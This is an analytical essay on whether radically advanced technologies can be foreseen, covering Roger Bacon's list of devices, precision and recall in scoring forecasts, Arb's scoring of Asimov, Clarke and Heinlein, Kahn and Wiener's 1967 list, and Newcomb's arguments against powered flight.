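# Can we imagine radically advanced technologies, and can we tell how foreseeable they are?

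## What does it mean to foresee a technology?

The foreseeability of a technology is the extent to which well-informed people could have described it, at some stated level of detail, before it existed. Historians, professional forecasters, philosophers and science fiction writers have studied the subject, mostly by comparing old predictions with what later happened. Foreseeability also matters for the argument that, in the far future, the tools of a much more advanced civilisation, or of a machine much cleverer than any human, would be as far beyond our guesses as an air conditioner was beyond those of a 10th-century builder. To judge that argument, we first have to distinguish the several achievements that the word "foresee" covers, because people often manage one without the others.

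### Function, mechanism, date, adoption, effects

Foreseeing a technology can mean foreseeing its function, mechanism, date, adoption or social effects. In the case of flight, "people will fly" is a forecast of function, while "a rigid wing will hold them up while an engine pushes them along" is a forecast of mechanism, which is a much bigger thing to know. Adoption includes how many people fly and who pays for it, and the social effects range from package holidays to bombed cities. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) makes a similar division. It defines technology forecasting as predicting the invention, timing, characteristics and performance, or rate of spread of a useful machine, material or process.

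Skill at one of these kinds of prediction does not carry over to the others. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher who tracked down many old technology predictions, reports in *Futurism's Track Record* that past futurists were fairly good at predicting what would be technically feasible, as long as they respected known physics. They tended to expect things too early, and they showed little ability to predict long-term social consequences or which working devices would sell. He calls these impressions and wishes someone would do a systematic survey. A reader who commented on his post gives the airship as an example. According to this reader, the idea dates from the late 17th century and the first prototype flew in the mid-19th, and writers before and after that flight imagined airships capturing cities and sinking navies. Almost all of them were wrong about how airships would be used, which depended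 on details such as the strength of the frame and wind drag.

A forecast that a technology will spread can fail because few people adopt it, even when the machine already works. *How Technology Changes Society* (Ogburn, 1947) gives the example of a newspaper sent by radio and printed by a machine in the home. Farmers might want the machine because their newspapers came late, but only those with electricity were likely to buy it, and newspapers from an ordinary printing press were cheap.

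Some forecasts concern only a technology's adoption and effects. Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) reproduces a US federal committee's list of 13 inventions that might soon spread widely, starting with a mechanical cotton picker that might displace millions of field workers in the South. Inventors had already built the cotton picker, so the committee didn't have to imagine it. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke thought effects were harder to imagine than inventions. In The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, the writer Kevin Kelly recalls Clarke's remark that anyone could imagine a horseless carriage, but that it was difficult to imagine the parking lots.

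### Roger Bacon's list

Roger Bacon, an English friar and natural philosopher, described self-moving vehicles and a flying machine in a 13th-century letter on the powers of art and nature and the emptiness of magic. A project page of the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science dates the letter to about the 1270s, while other editors put it a decade or so earlier. *In the Cloud* gives a modern English version of the passage, in which Bacon says it is possible to make great ships that one man can steer and that outrun ships full of oarsmen, a car that moves at enormous speed with no living creature to pull it, and a device in which a man can fly. He also mentions equipment for walking on the sea bed.

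He describes function well. He even gives a performance target for the ship, which should need only one man at the helm and go faster than a ship with a full crew of rowers. But he gives no mechanism for the ship or the car. He doesn't mention an engine or fuel, or say what turns the wheels. A Victorian could have read the ship as a paddle steamer and the car as a locomotive, while a reader today thinks of an oil tanker and a family car. Descriptions loose enough to fit all four machines would not have helped anyone build one.

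Bacon did offer a mechanism for the flying machine, but it was the wrong one. A man sits in the middle and turns a crank, which makes artificial wings beat the air like a bird's. The English translation of 1659, *Friar Bacon His Discovery of the Miracles of Art, Nature, and Magick*, also has the man turn an instrument that moves the wings, so the crank is not a modern translator's invention. Clarke quoted a version without that detail in a 1962 book chapter on failed predictions, reprinted in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), and declared that everything in the passage had come true. That is a fair verdict on function, but the aircraft that people travel in hold their wings still or spin them. The theory also came much later. Cayley's *On Aerial Navigation* set out to state the fundamental principles of flight in 1809, more than five centuries after Bacon's letter, and most of another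 century passed before the Wright brothers got a powered aeroplane off the ground.

Bacon does not say when his ships, cars and flying machines would appear, who would use them or what they would change. It is unclear whether he was forecasting at all, because he wrote that such devices "have been made in antiquity and in our own time". He said he knew of them all except the flying machine, which he had not seen, though he knew a wise man who had thought out how to make it. He also believed that Alexander the Great had already explored the sea floor, so his confidence rested partly on false history. It also rested on a theory, which he called *scientia experimentalis*, that a fuller grasp of nature's laws and of the properties of things would let people build wonderful devices. That was sound as a general expectation, but it would have supported almost any machine he could name.

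Bacon also named devices that Clarke left out, and his record looks perfect only if we quote the four best items and omit the rest. One is a hoist, three fingers high and four wide, with which a man can get himself and his companions out of prison. Another lets one man drag a thousand others towards him against their will. Bacon also hoped for a globe that would turn by itself in step with the heavens, but nobody has ever made a globe that the sky turns.

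### Precision and recall

Two measures used to evaluate search engines help avoid that kind of scoring. *Precision* is the share of forecasts that came true. Among important technologies that arrived, *recall* is the share that someone had forecast.

Suppose people made 100 forecasts and 50 came true. Precision is 50%. In the same period, 40 major inventions arrived, but the 50 successful forecasts covered only 10 of them, because some were duplicates and others were about trivial things. Recall is 10/40, or 25%. A newspaper could truthfully report either that half the forecasts came true or that the forecasters missed three-quarters of the major inventions.

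Either number is easy to raise on its own. A forecaster who makes one safe prediction and gets it right has a precision of 100% and, against those 40 inventions, a recall of 2.5%. Science fiction has the opposite problem, high recall with low precision. In the discussion under *Futurism's Track Record*, one reader complained that futurists had failed to foresee home computers and the web. Another answered that Murray Leinster's 1946 story "A Logic Named Joe" had networked home computers and something like a search engine. A third pointed out that the pulp magazines printed so many varied stories that one can find a plausible match for nearly any invention. All three have a point. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 story ideas include a match for 36 of the 40 inventions, which is a recall of 90%. If only 400 of the ideas came true, precision is 4%, and a reader in 1946 had no way of telling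 which 400.

Both numbers also depend on the level of detail at which forecasts are scored. Bacon's flying machine counts as a correct forecast if the scorer considers only its function, but not if he considers its mechanism, so a recall figure means little without the level of detail used. The National Research Council committee preferred to judge a forecast by whether it led to better decisions than people would have made without it. That test suits someone deciding how to spend money, but it misses inventions that nobody forecast, because there is no forecast to judge.

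Forecasters normally ask what will be invented, but recall also raises the question of whether we can know how much of it we are able to foresee. We don't need to answer the first question to answer the second. A meteorologist cannot tell you whether it will rain three weeks from today, but she knows quite well how fast her forecasts get worse after the first few days, because she can check thousands of old ones.

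Technology forecasters have a harder time measuring recall. If half of all such forecasts usually come true, they can guess that about 50 of today's 100 will. But to calculate recall, they would need to count all the important inventions still to come, including those nobody has thought of. If today's forecasts cover 10 of them, recall is 83% if there turn out to be 12 and 5% if there turn out to be 200. Today's list of forecasts would look the same in both cases. Forecasters can use the recall from a past period, but then they have to assume that the future will be about as surprising as that period was.

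One response is to consider a wider range of futures. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, surveys the ways people explore the future of AI, from novels to expert surveys and role-play, and concludes that none of them predicts it reliably. He still values them for expanding the range of futures that people consider, which should mean fewer surprises. This improves recall but lowers precision, because a larger share of the futures considered will never happen.

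### Inventing, recognising, understanding

All of this concerns what people come up with unaided, but there are easier tests. You pass the *recognition test* if you would expect a machine to work after seeing its complete design, with no explanation of why it should. This is easier than inventing the machine, because you don't have to produce the design yourself, but harder than understanding it, because a teacher can't supply the facts you are missing.

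A person can pass the recognition test for a design and still be completely wrong about what will become of it. Charles Babbage worked out the principles of a mechanical computer in the 19th century but never finished one. Clarke relates that about a dozen years after Babbage's death, his biographer granted that the machine was possible in theory but added that it would "doubtless" remain only a theoretical possibility forever.

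In his own version of the test, Clarke imagined showing modern machines to Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin. He expected all four to see how a diesel engine, a car, a steam turbine or a helicopter worked once they had got over their surprise at the workmanship. But he thought even the components of a television, a computer, a nuclear reactor or a radar set would baffle them. Kelly, who calls this the "perplex the ancient" test, knew of no data behind Clarke's choices and admits that his own updated list is subjective too.

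The test is also looser than it looks. Clarke asks whether the ancients could explain a machine they are shown, and if it is running, they already know that it works. Kelly's version is looser still. He lets teleportation pass, although nobody today knows how to do it, because Leonardo would grasp the basic idea, which only requires recognizing what the technology does. Neither version tests whether the ancients could have picked the right blueprint out of a pile of wrong ones.

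Clarke's example of the atomic bomb comes closer. If you had told a physicist in 1890 that two pieces of uranium 235, brought together suddenly, would release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal, he would have called it nonsense. He would have had good reasons, because energy has to come from somewhere and no chemical reaction yields a millionth as much. Though well informed and given at least an outline of the design, he would have rejected it because he lacked a fact about atomic nuclei. Clarke also claimed that almost all scientists would have laughed at the idea right up to 1940. That is harder to believe, given that Leo Szilard had filed a patent on a neutron chain reaction in 1934 and news of fission had reached physicists everywhere by early 1939.

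Archimedes and Franklin lacked physics that nobody had discovered yet, but people can learn physics, so the bomb does not show that anyone was incapable of understanding it. Clarke was wrong, if taken literally, when he wrote that the parts of a reactor or a radar set would be incomprehensible to any man born before the 20th century. Robert Watson-Watt, who led Britain's early work on radar, was born in 1892.

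### A weak claim and a strong claim

The claim that future technology will surprise us may mean two things. The weak claim is that some important technologies will arrive that nobody forecast. The strong claim is that we would not recognise the best future solutions to our problems. If someone handed us the designs without the science behind them, we would not expect them to work.

The weak claim has plenty of support. The philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people could never know the chemical make-up of the heavenly bodies, but scientists later used the spectroscope to determine it. Röntgen's discovery of X-rays in 1895 let doctors look inside a living body, which Clarke says even the most daring prophet had never suggested.

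But people can easily understand a technology they didn't foresee. The stethoscope began in 1816 as a roll of paper that the French physician René Laennec held to a patient's chest. An ancient Greek doctor who had never thought of such a thing would have understood its use at once. If nobody forecast the stethoscope, it lowers recall and so supports the weak claim, but it doesn't support the strong one.

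Clarke tended not to separate foreseeing what a technology will do from foreseeing how it will work. The Technium reports his warning that a reasonable-sounding prediction is probably wrong, and that nobody would believe a true account of the future. He then predicted that you would be able to call a man without knowing whether he was in Tahiti, Bali or London. Mobile phones proved him right. His listeners could understand his prediction without any new physics, but a handset's circuit diagram would have been much harder for them to follow. People can easily believe what a future technology will do without understanding how it will work, so the claim that nobody would believe a true account, like a recall figure, needs to specify which of these it covers.

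The strong claim is also only about the best method. Future engineers may have a way of storing energy that we would not recognise, while a method we would recognise does nearly as well. The claim would then be true of energy storage but matter very little. It also need not hold for every problem. Nobody will find an unrecognisable way of winning at noughts and crosses, because people have already worked through every line of play.

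Evidence for the strong claim has to come from cases like the two pieces of uranium, where informed people could see the design and still reject it because they lacked a fact. The reason for the rejection matters. The astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that flight was impossible even though, as Clarke points out, the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. Clarke attributed the mistake to a lack of courage, and if he was right, it doesn't show that the aeroplane was beyond the understanding of Newcomb's age. A list of inventions that nobody predicted, however long, is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how people would have judged the designs if they had seen them.

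## How much of today's technology had people foreseen?

Most people who have scored old technology forecasts find that between a third and a half came true, although one strict scorer put several famous futurists at 10% or less. The scores differ partly because some forecasters were better than others, and partly because the scorers picked different kinds of forecast and had different rules for calling one correct. Nearly all of them measured precision (the share of forecasts that came true), which is much easier to measure than recall (the share of today's technology that people had forecast).

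### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a project to score past forecasts, which Holden Karnofsky commissioned in 2022 when he was co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. The economist Tyler Cowen had raised a common objection to such ideas by asking how well past thinkers predicted the future, leaving aside those who are famous for getting big things right. Karnofsky therefore wanted forecasters who were famous for something else. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he vaguely remembered that people called them the Big Three of science fiction. The scorers ignored their fiction.

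The firm Arb Research did the work in about eight weeks. It collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, roughly a third of the three men's non-fiction, and searched them for predictions with software and by hand. Contractors helped score the hundreds of predictions as right, wrong or ambiguous. Near misses counted as ambiguous. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

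The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 to 5, where 1 meant already general knowledge, 2 expert consensus, 3 speculative but on trend, 4 above trend or unusually detailed, and 5 "prescient", with no trend to go on. The table gives Karnofsky's results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The percentages leave out ambiguous predictions, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

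| | All predictions right | Technology only | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a crewed expedition being planned, and that people would study documents and read books on the screens of their phones. He also thought that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983, and many of his correct predictions were only that progress would be unexciting. Heinlein wrote in one place that we would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that colds, cancer and tooth decay would all be conquered, so he was almost certain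 to be right about colds in one place and wrong in the other.

Getting half of these predictions right is harder than calling half of a series of coin tosses, because a specific claim about telephones fifty years ahead can be wrong in many ways. Karnofsky thought half was impressive for predictions like Asimov's. He called Heinlein's record bad, Clarke's somewhere in between, and the overall record "fine", but admitted that he had no benchmark and that others might read the same list differently.

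The difficulty ratings were meant to help with this, but both Asimov and Clarke did better on the hard predictions than on the easy ones. Without the hard predictions, Asimov got 13 of 31 right (42%) and Clarke 115 of 253 (45%). That could be luck, since the hard groups are small. Hindsight could also explain it, because the scorers had to guess how a claim would have sounded decades earlier when they already knew how things turned out. Few people would call a prediction of hovering cars "prescient", however bold it was in 1964. The ratings were also unstable. Clarke's prediction that we could reach a friend without knowing where he was started as a 4 or higher, but someone later rescored it as a 3, which Karnofsky thought was a mistake.

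### Disputed scores

Arb published its data and offered $5 for every cell it changed because of a reader's correction, and several readers took up the offer. In 1949, Heinlein had predicted that space travel would arrive in much less than fifty years, which Arb marked wrong. One reader objected that Sputnik was launched only eight years later. The person who had collected the data replied that Heinlein meant travel for the masses, because in the lines just before the prediction a couple talk about visiting an elderly aunt who has moved to the Moon.

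The same reader had more success challenging the score for Heinlein's prediction that a giant radar net and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft across a continent. Arb had marked it correct, apparently because autopilots exist and the US Air Force has had an airborne command post. The data collector agreed that this was an error and changed the score to ambiguous, though the reader would have called the prediction simply wrong. Another reader wondered why Asimov had predicted in 1990 that people would build permanent cities in space within ten years. In fact, the passage gave no date more precise than the year 3000, so the prediction was counted as not yet resolved.

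A few corrections like these hardly change the overall result for several hundred predictions, but they matter in the smaller groups. Karnofsky's strictest category contains only difficult technology predictions with a definite date. In it, Asimov has six predictions that are clearly right or wrong, Clarke eleven and Heinlein one. Asimov got five of his six right, and changing one score would move his result by 17 percentage points.

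Scoring by hand is also slow, which is one reason there are so few studies of this kind. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer tried to automate the scoring with language models, using a newspaper article by Asimov that Arb had already scored. OpenAI's GPT-4o found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same text. o1, an early reasoning model, was more consistent, finding 12 to 17. In the run that Spicer reports, the model found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. He suspects that it missed the rest because it combined some predictions and excluded others that weren't about technology.

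Spicer checked the automated scores only against Arb's, so any errors in Arb's scores carry over. He also adjusted his prompt several times to bring the model's scores, which were usually harsher, closer to Arb's, and he reports no test on an article he hadn't used for the adjustments. Seven out of ten therefore probably overstates the agreement, and it doesn't show which scorer was right in the other three cases. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see*, a post asking readers which forecasters to score next, he called the results promising but preliminary. Both models are now well out of date. A newer one might find more of the predictions, but it would still need a rule for deciding what Heinlein meant when a prediction was ambiguous.

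### A much harsher verdict

A software engineer who graded well-known futurists reached a much more negative conclusion than Karnofsky. He took the names from Wikipedia's list of futurists so that his own choices would not bias the result. He could not grade several of them because their predictions were too vague or too far ahead. Of those he could grade, the inventor Ray Kurzweil got 7% right, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Kurzweil's score was based on a Wikipedia list of 59 predictions, of which 4 were right. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had linked to the same list in an article that put Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%.

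The treatment of near misses can explain only a small part of the gap between 44% and 7%. Karnofsky drops them along with the ambiguous cases, while the engineer counts them as misses. Across the three writers, 171 predictions were right, 218 were wrong and 69 were ambiguous or near misses. Leaving out the 69 gives 44% right, and counting them all as failures gives 37%.

The engineer also objected to what Arb had accepted as a prediction. Arb had scored as right a string of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport, and a statement that something "may well" happen. He would have excluded both, which seems right, since no outcome could have proved them wrong. But he conceded that the three writers would still do much better than his futurists under stricter scoring.

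Dates probably explain more of the gap. Kurzweil tied his predictions to particular years, often only ten or twenty years away. For example, he expected that telephones in the early 2000s would translate between callers. The engineer marked that wrong because such phones worked very badly in 2010, though they are on sale today. If Asimov had made the same prediction in 1964 without a date, a scorer would probably give him credit. So Kurzweil's score may be low largely because he expected technologies too early, whereas much of what the three writers got right had no date attached.

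The people were different too. Kurzweil and the others made their names as futurists partly by promising dramatic change, and the engineer found that they extended trends such as the falling cost of computing well past the point where specialists expected trouble. Dixon, for example, saw the price of phone lines falling and concluded that homes would soon have a great many. The three writers may not be a fair sample of thoughtful people either. One of Karnofsky's readers suggested that science fiction writers become classics partly because the futures they imagined don't look silly later. Another pointed out that Asimov also wrote extensively about real science and often spoke about the future in public.

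To show that better forecasting was possible, the engineer cited people he remembered as having been right. The programmer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions from 2004 right, and Microsoft's leaders wrote memos in the 1990s that described the coming importance of the web browser in some detail. The engineer thinks they did well because they knew their subject far better than the futurists did. That is plausible, but by choosing people he remembered as right, he left out well-informed people who were wrong. He does mention one, Microsoft's chief executive Steve Ballmer, who saw no chance of the iPhone taking a significant share of the market.

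The same set of votes can produce very different scores, depending on how they are counted. Karnofsky cites two projects in which volunteers rated predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999. For 2009, the ratings were split about evenly between "true or weakly true" and "false or weakly false". For 2019, false ratings outnumbered true ones by almost three to one, with 52% flatly false. But the engineer noticed that the 2019 figures are shares of all the votes cast, and that volunteers had chosen which predictions to rate. When he averaged the votes on each prediction instead, only 3 of 105 came out as "true".

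His method also has a problem, because averaging pulls ratings towards the middle. The volunteers used a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false), so if four people vote 1 and one votes 5, the average is 1.8 and the prediction becomes "weakly true". Averaging also lowers the share rated flatly false, from 52% of the votes to 30% of the predictions (32 out of 105). Neither way of counting is obviously right, and quoting only the 3 gives just the half of the result that looks worst for Kurzweil.

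Karnofsky thinks today's forecasts about AI deserve more trust than these old predictions because the people making them survey experts, write long reports and practise assigning probabilities. The engineer answers that a probability is no more reliable than the guess it is based on. A record of casual remarks by novelists can't settle that dispute, but it is evidence against the view that thoughtful people are always hopeless at predicting what will happen thirty years ahead.

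### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes how Richard Albright scored the list in 2002. Albright asked eight experts to rate each item separately as "Bingo" (1), "Okay" (2), "Not Yet" (3), "Oops" (4) or "What?" (5). An item counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% of the items met that threshold.

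The cut-off is a little odd, because the scale mixes up whether a thing happened with how remarkable the prediction was. If half the experts say "Bingo" and half say "Not Yet", the average is exactly 2 and the item passes. If half say "Okay" and half say "Not Yet", it fails, although the experts are just as divided about whether it happened. Muehlhauser also notes that averaging such ratings is technically improper, though he doubts it changed the overall picture.

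The four items with the best ratings were cheap high-capacity communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to the home, and lasers. The four with the worst ratings were long-term human hibernation, short-term human hibernation, cheap missile defence, and the use of nuclear explosives for work such as mining and digging. Albright's own breakdown by field was similar, with about 80% of the forecasts right in computing and communications and less than half right in every other field. He linked this to the long, steady fall in the cost of computing and communication, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

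Kahn and Wiener seem to have been far too confident. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for the great likelihood of each item, and that they would probably agree about 90 to 95 per cent of the time. This could mean only that they thought each item had a decent chance, but a second list that Muehlhauser found suggests they meant more. It has 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet even money, give or take a factor of five (odds from 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities from 17% to 83%). If they considered the first list likelier than that, they must have given each of its items a probability above 83%, yet fewer than half came true.

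Karnofsky, looking at the same result, distinguishes overconfident predictions from uninformative ones. He sees a pattern in which people get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right but look foolish because they stated them with great certainty. A list of a hundred bold ideas of which 45 come true could still be very useful to an investor who didn't expect 90. But we don't know what an ordinary engineer in 1967 would have said about the same hundred items, and if he would also have got 45 right, the book added nothing.

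### Method, horizon and field

Larger reviews have tried to find which kinds of forecast are most accurate. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes one that Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, prepared for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense in 2012. Accuracy depended most on the method and how far ahead the forecaster was looking. Extending a measured trend predicted timing better than asking for opinions did.

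As part of this research, Fye and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of a forecast and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were best at predicting when events would happen, but the events experts predicted were the most likely to happen at all. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, but the data couldn't explain why. Albright's explanation, that computing had unusually steady trends, would fit this finding.

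Kurzweil also did much worse with his twenty-year predictions than with his ten-year ones. This is weak evidence that accuracy falls with longer horizons, because he may have saved his wilder ideas for the later date. In politics and economics, people often cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on expert forecasts to say that accuracy falls towards chance after about five years. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked up the scores and found a smaller drop between short-term and longer-term forecasts than he had assumed. When Tetlock published those results in 2005, very few of his ten-year questions, and none of his 25-year ones, had come due.

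For longer horizons, Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, set out to check at least 400 forecasts and compare them by method, time frame and field. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, found it difficult to learn from the results. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, a group in 1964 expected "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, without saying how often a reliable forecast may be wrong. Others are precise but hard to check, such as a forecast that 400 cities would pass a million inhabitants by 2000. Mullins found two sources, but they only gave figures for other years, and there was some doubt about what counts as a city.

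Even his examples of precise forecasts can be scored in more than one way. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, when the true figure was a little over 6.1 billion. That forecast is excellent if we allow an error of 5%, but wrong if we allow only 1%. Another, from 1977, was that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. New cars did, but the cars on the road averaged about 22.

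Muehlhauser's larger complaint is that there is usually no baseline to compare a forecast with. Tetlock could calculate how well random guessing would do because his questions had a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, shrink or stay the same. Nobody can do that for a forecast like "human hibernation". Fye and colleagues and Mullins did compare their forecasts with random guessing, but Muehlhauser did not find their baselines convincing. It's also hard to tell whether a method caused better results when forecasters chose their own methods, since people may use trend lines mainly for questions that already have good data.

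The overall accuracy rates vary too much to average. Karnofsky mentions two further papers that found 76% and 37%, and he declines to interpret them without knowing how hard the predictions were. Kott and Perconti, in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018), scored what writers of the 1990s had expected armies to have by 2020, from missiles to electronic warfare, and judged the accuracy quite high. Armies plan and pay for their weapons decades in advance, so these writers could learn something about 2020 from existing projects, whereas Asimov had no budget documents to consult about the phone.

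### Feasibility, timing and social effects

We can use these records to test Muehlhauser's impression that futurists judge feasibility better than dates or social effects. He adds in *Futurism’s Track Record* that educated opinion in any period almost always badly underestimates what will become feasible, so futurists do well partly by comparison.

Arb's data support the contrast between feasibility and social effects. Across the three writers, 110 of 216 predictions about technology alone (51%) were right. The other 173 were about how technology would interact with the economy or culture, and only 61 of them (35%) were right. All three writers did better on technology alone. The gap was largest for Asimov, who got 73% of his technology predictions right and 32% of the others, though the first figure is based on only 15 predictions.

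Kahn and Wiener's failures suggest the same thing. Their forecast about nuclear explosives has one of the worst ratings on the list, yet the United States had already tested nuclear excavation in 1962 by blasting an enormous crater in the Nevada desert. The explosion moved a great deal of earth, but it also spread radioactive fallout, and people did not want it. Scientific American makes a similar point in a report card on Asimov's 1964 predictions. Politics and money held back the desert solar power stations and worldwide birth control campaign he predicted more than any lack of technical means did.

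The evidence on timing is mixed. According to the magazine, almost every new technology arrives later than science fiction writers imagine, and Kurzweil's record fits that. But Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Both may be true. Their collection included many sober forecasts by governments and companies, and people planning budgets have less reason to predict early dates than writers trying to sell books.

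We should also expect feasibility judgements to score well even if futurists have no special skill at them, because they are hard to prove wrong. A prediction that something will happen by 2000 is wrong if it hasn't happened by then, but a claim that something is possible has no deadline. Unless it breaks a known law of physics, it can only be confirmed or remain unresolved. Muehlhauser scores the unresolved claims by checking which way expert opinion has moved since they were made. In 1955, for example, few intellectuals outside a small group that included Alan Turing thought that machines could match human intelligence, and many more did by the time Muehlhauser wrote. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it lets a prediction score well because it has become popular.

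### What the forecasters left out

All these scorers began with forecasts, so their percentages don't measure how much of today's technology people foresaw. To measure that share (recall), someone would have to choose the important inventions first, without looking at old predictions, and then search for anyone who had described them before a fixed date. We mostly have examples instead. Scientific American says that not even Asimov saw the Internet coming, and a commenter on *Futurism’s Track Record* counts antibiotics among the embarrassing misses.

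Both examples become less clear if we look at what other people wrote. Kahn and Wiener's best-rated forecast, in a 1967 book, was for cheap, high-capacity communication, worldwide and local, that reached homes and businesses, possibly using satellites, lasers and "light pipes". This fairly describes broadband over optical fibre. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that a central store of data, with wide access for people looking up information, would arrive between 1971 and 1991. Neither forecast included web pages or the ability of anyone to publish them, so whether people foresaw the Internet depends on how much of it they had to describe. As for antibiotics, the German scientist Paul Ehrlich was looking for chemicals that would kill microbes without harming the patient some twenty years before Alexander Fleming noticed penicillin. Ehrlich had in mind what antibiotics would do, but didn't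 expect to get them from a mould.

Clarke came closest to counting how many inventions people had foreseen. His 1962 book *Profiles of the Future* has one list of expected inventions and another of unexpected ones. The expected list has things people had imagined for centuries, such as cars, flying machines, submarines and spaceships, along with invisibility, immortality and telepathy. The unexpected list has things that already existed and that, as far as Clarke knew, nobody had foreseen much in advance, such as X-rays, nuclear energy, photography, sound recording and the transistor.

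Seven of the roughly eighteen items on the expected list clearly existed by 1962: cars, flying machines, steam engines, submarines, spaceships, telephones and the transmutation of elements. The unexpected list mixes inventions with pure science such as relativity, and if we leave the science out, about ten technologies remain. So people had foreseen about 7 of the 17 technologies that existed, which gives a rough recall of 41%. Precision is about the same, because most of the other eleven expected items had not arrived.

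But Clarke picked every item himself to show that the future is full of surprises. He also decided what counted as one invention. "Electronics" is a single entry on his unexpected list. If he had split it into radar, computers and electron microscopes, recall would have dropped without any change in what people had foreseen.

He missed some predictions as well. In 1760 the French writer Charles-François Tiphaigne de la Roche published *Giphantie*, a story in which spirits coat a canvas with a sticky substance, hold it up to a scene and leave it to dry in the dark with the image fixed on it. A century earlier, Cyrano de Bergerac wrote about people on the Moon who listen to clockwork books. If we move photography and sound recording to the expected list, recall rises from 41% to 53%. Both additions come from just two old French novels, so searching more books would probably raise recall further,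 though this usually lowers precision.

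## Why is it hard to imagine what does not yet exist?

People fail to foresee an invention either because they misjudge facts they already have or because nobody has yet discovered a fact they need. In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke called the first mistake a failure of nerve. The would-be prophet has all the relevant facts but can't see that they lead to an "inescapable conclusion" (quoted in Arsov, 2025, *Quotes*). The second is a failure of imagination. *Hazards of Prophecy* (Clarke, 1962) describes it as reasoning correctly from the available facts while the vital ones are undiscovered, and not admitting that such facts might exist.

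Only a failure of imagination, in which a vital fact is missing, supports the claim that some technologies cannot be foreseen. A braver or cleverer forecaster can avoid a failure of nerve, but may do no better than anyone else without that fact.

### Newcomb and the flying machine

Clarke's best-known example of a failure of nerve is the astronomer Simon Newcomb. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb argued that a machine able to carry even one man at will would require "the discovery of some new metal or some new force". His main argument was that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight (2³) but its wing area by only four (2²), so each square foot of wing has to hold up twice as much. He concluded that the first machine to fly would be the smallest, built by a watchmaker and able to carry nothing heavier than an insect.

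The geometry is correct, but lift is proportional to the wing area times the square of the speed, so the doubled machine can hold itself up by flying about 1.4 times (√2) as fast. That takes a more powerful engine, which is a real difficulty. But we can't work out from the scaling law alone at what size engines become too weak. We also need measurements of actual engines and wings, and Newcomb didn't work through any.

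Other people had better evidence. In 1896 Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew an unpiloted steam-driven model with a wingspan of about 14 feet for more than half a mile. He then announced that he had finished his part of the work, "the demonstration of the practicability of mechanical flight" (reprinted by the Library of America, 2013). His article appeared in *McClure's Magazine*, which published Newcomb's prediction about the watchmaker four years later.

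Newcomb returned to the subject in 1903, in an essay later included in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. By then he knew that the inventor Hiram Maxim had built a machine that lifted itself off its track. He also accepted Alexander Graham Bell's point that a designer could get round the scaling law by changing the design instead of enlarging it. But he couldn't see how a pilot would ever land, since a machine that stopped moving would fall, even though Otto Lilienthal had landed safely after nearly all of his about two thousand glides in the 1890s. Newcomb thought he had shown, as conclusively as anyone can show a physical fact, that known materials and forces could not produce a practical flying machine. The Wright brothers flew that December. When Harry Atwood flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* pointed out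 that his machine had needed no new forces or materials.

Newcomb was quite willing to speculate, although Clarke blamed a lack of courage. He thought physicists might one day learn to control gravity, and he expected the 20th century to progress in ways nobody could anticipate. He also claimed that the wisest person alive in 1801 could not have imagined the steamship or the railway. This was wrong too, because John Fitch had carried passengers by steamboat in 1790, and Erasmus Darwin predicted steam-driven barges and cars in a poem published a year later. Newcomb's mistakes were about facts already known at the time, even though he left plenty of room for unknown ones.

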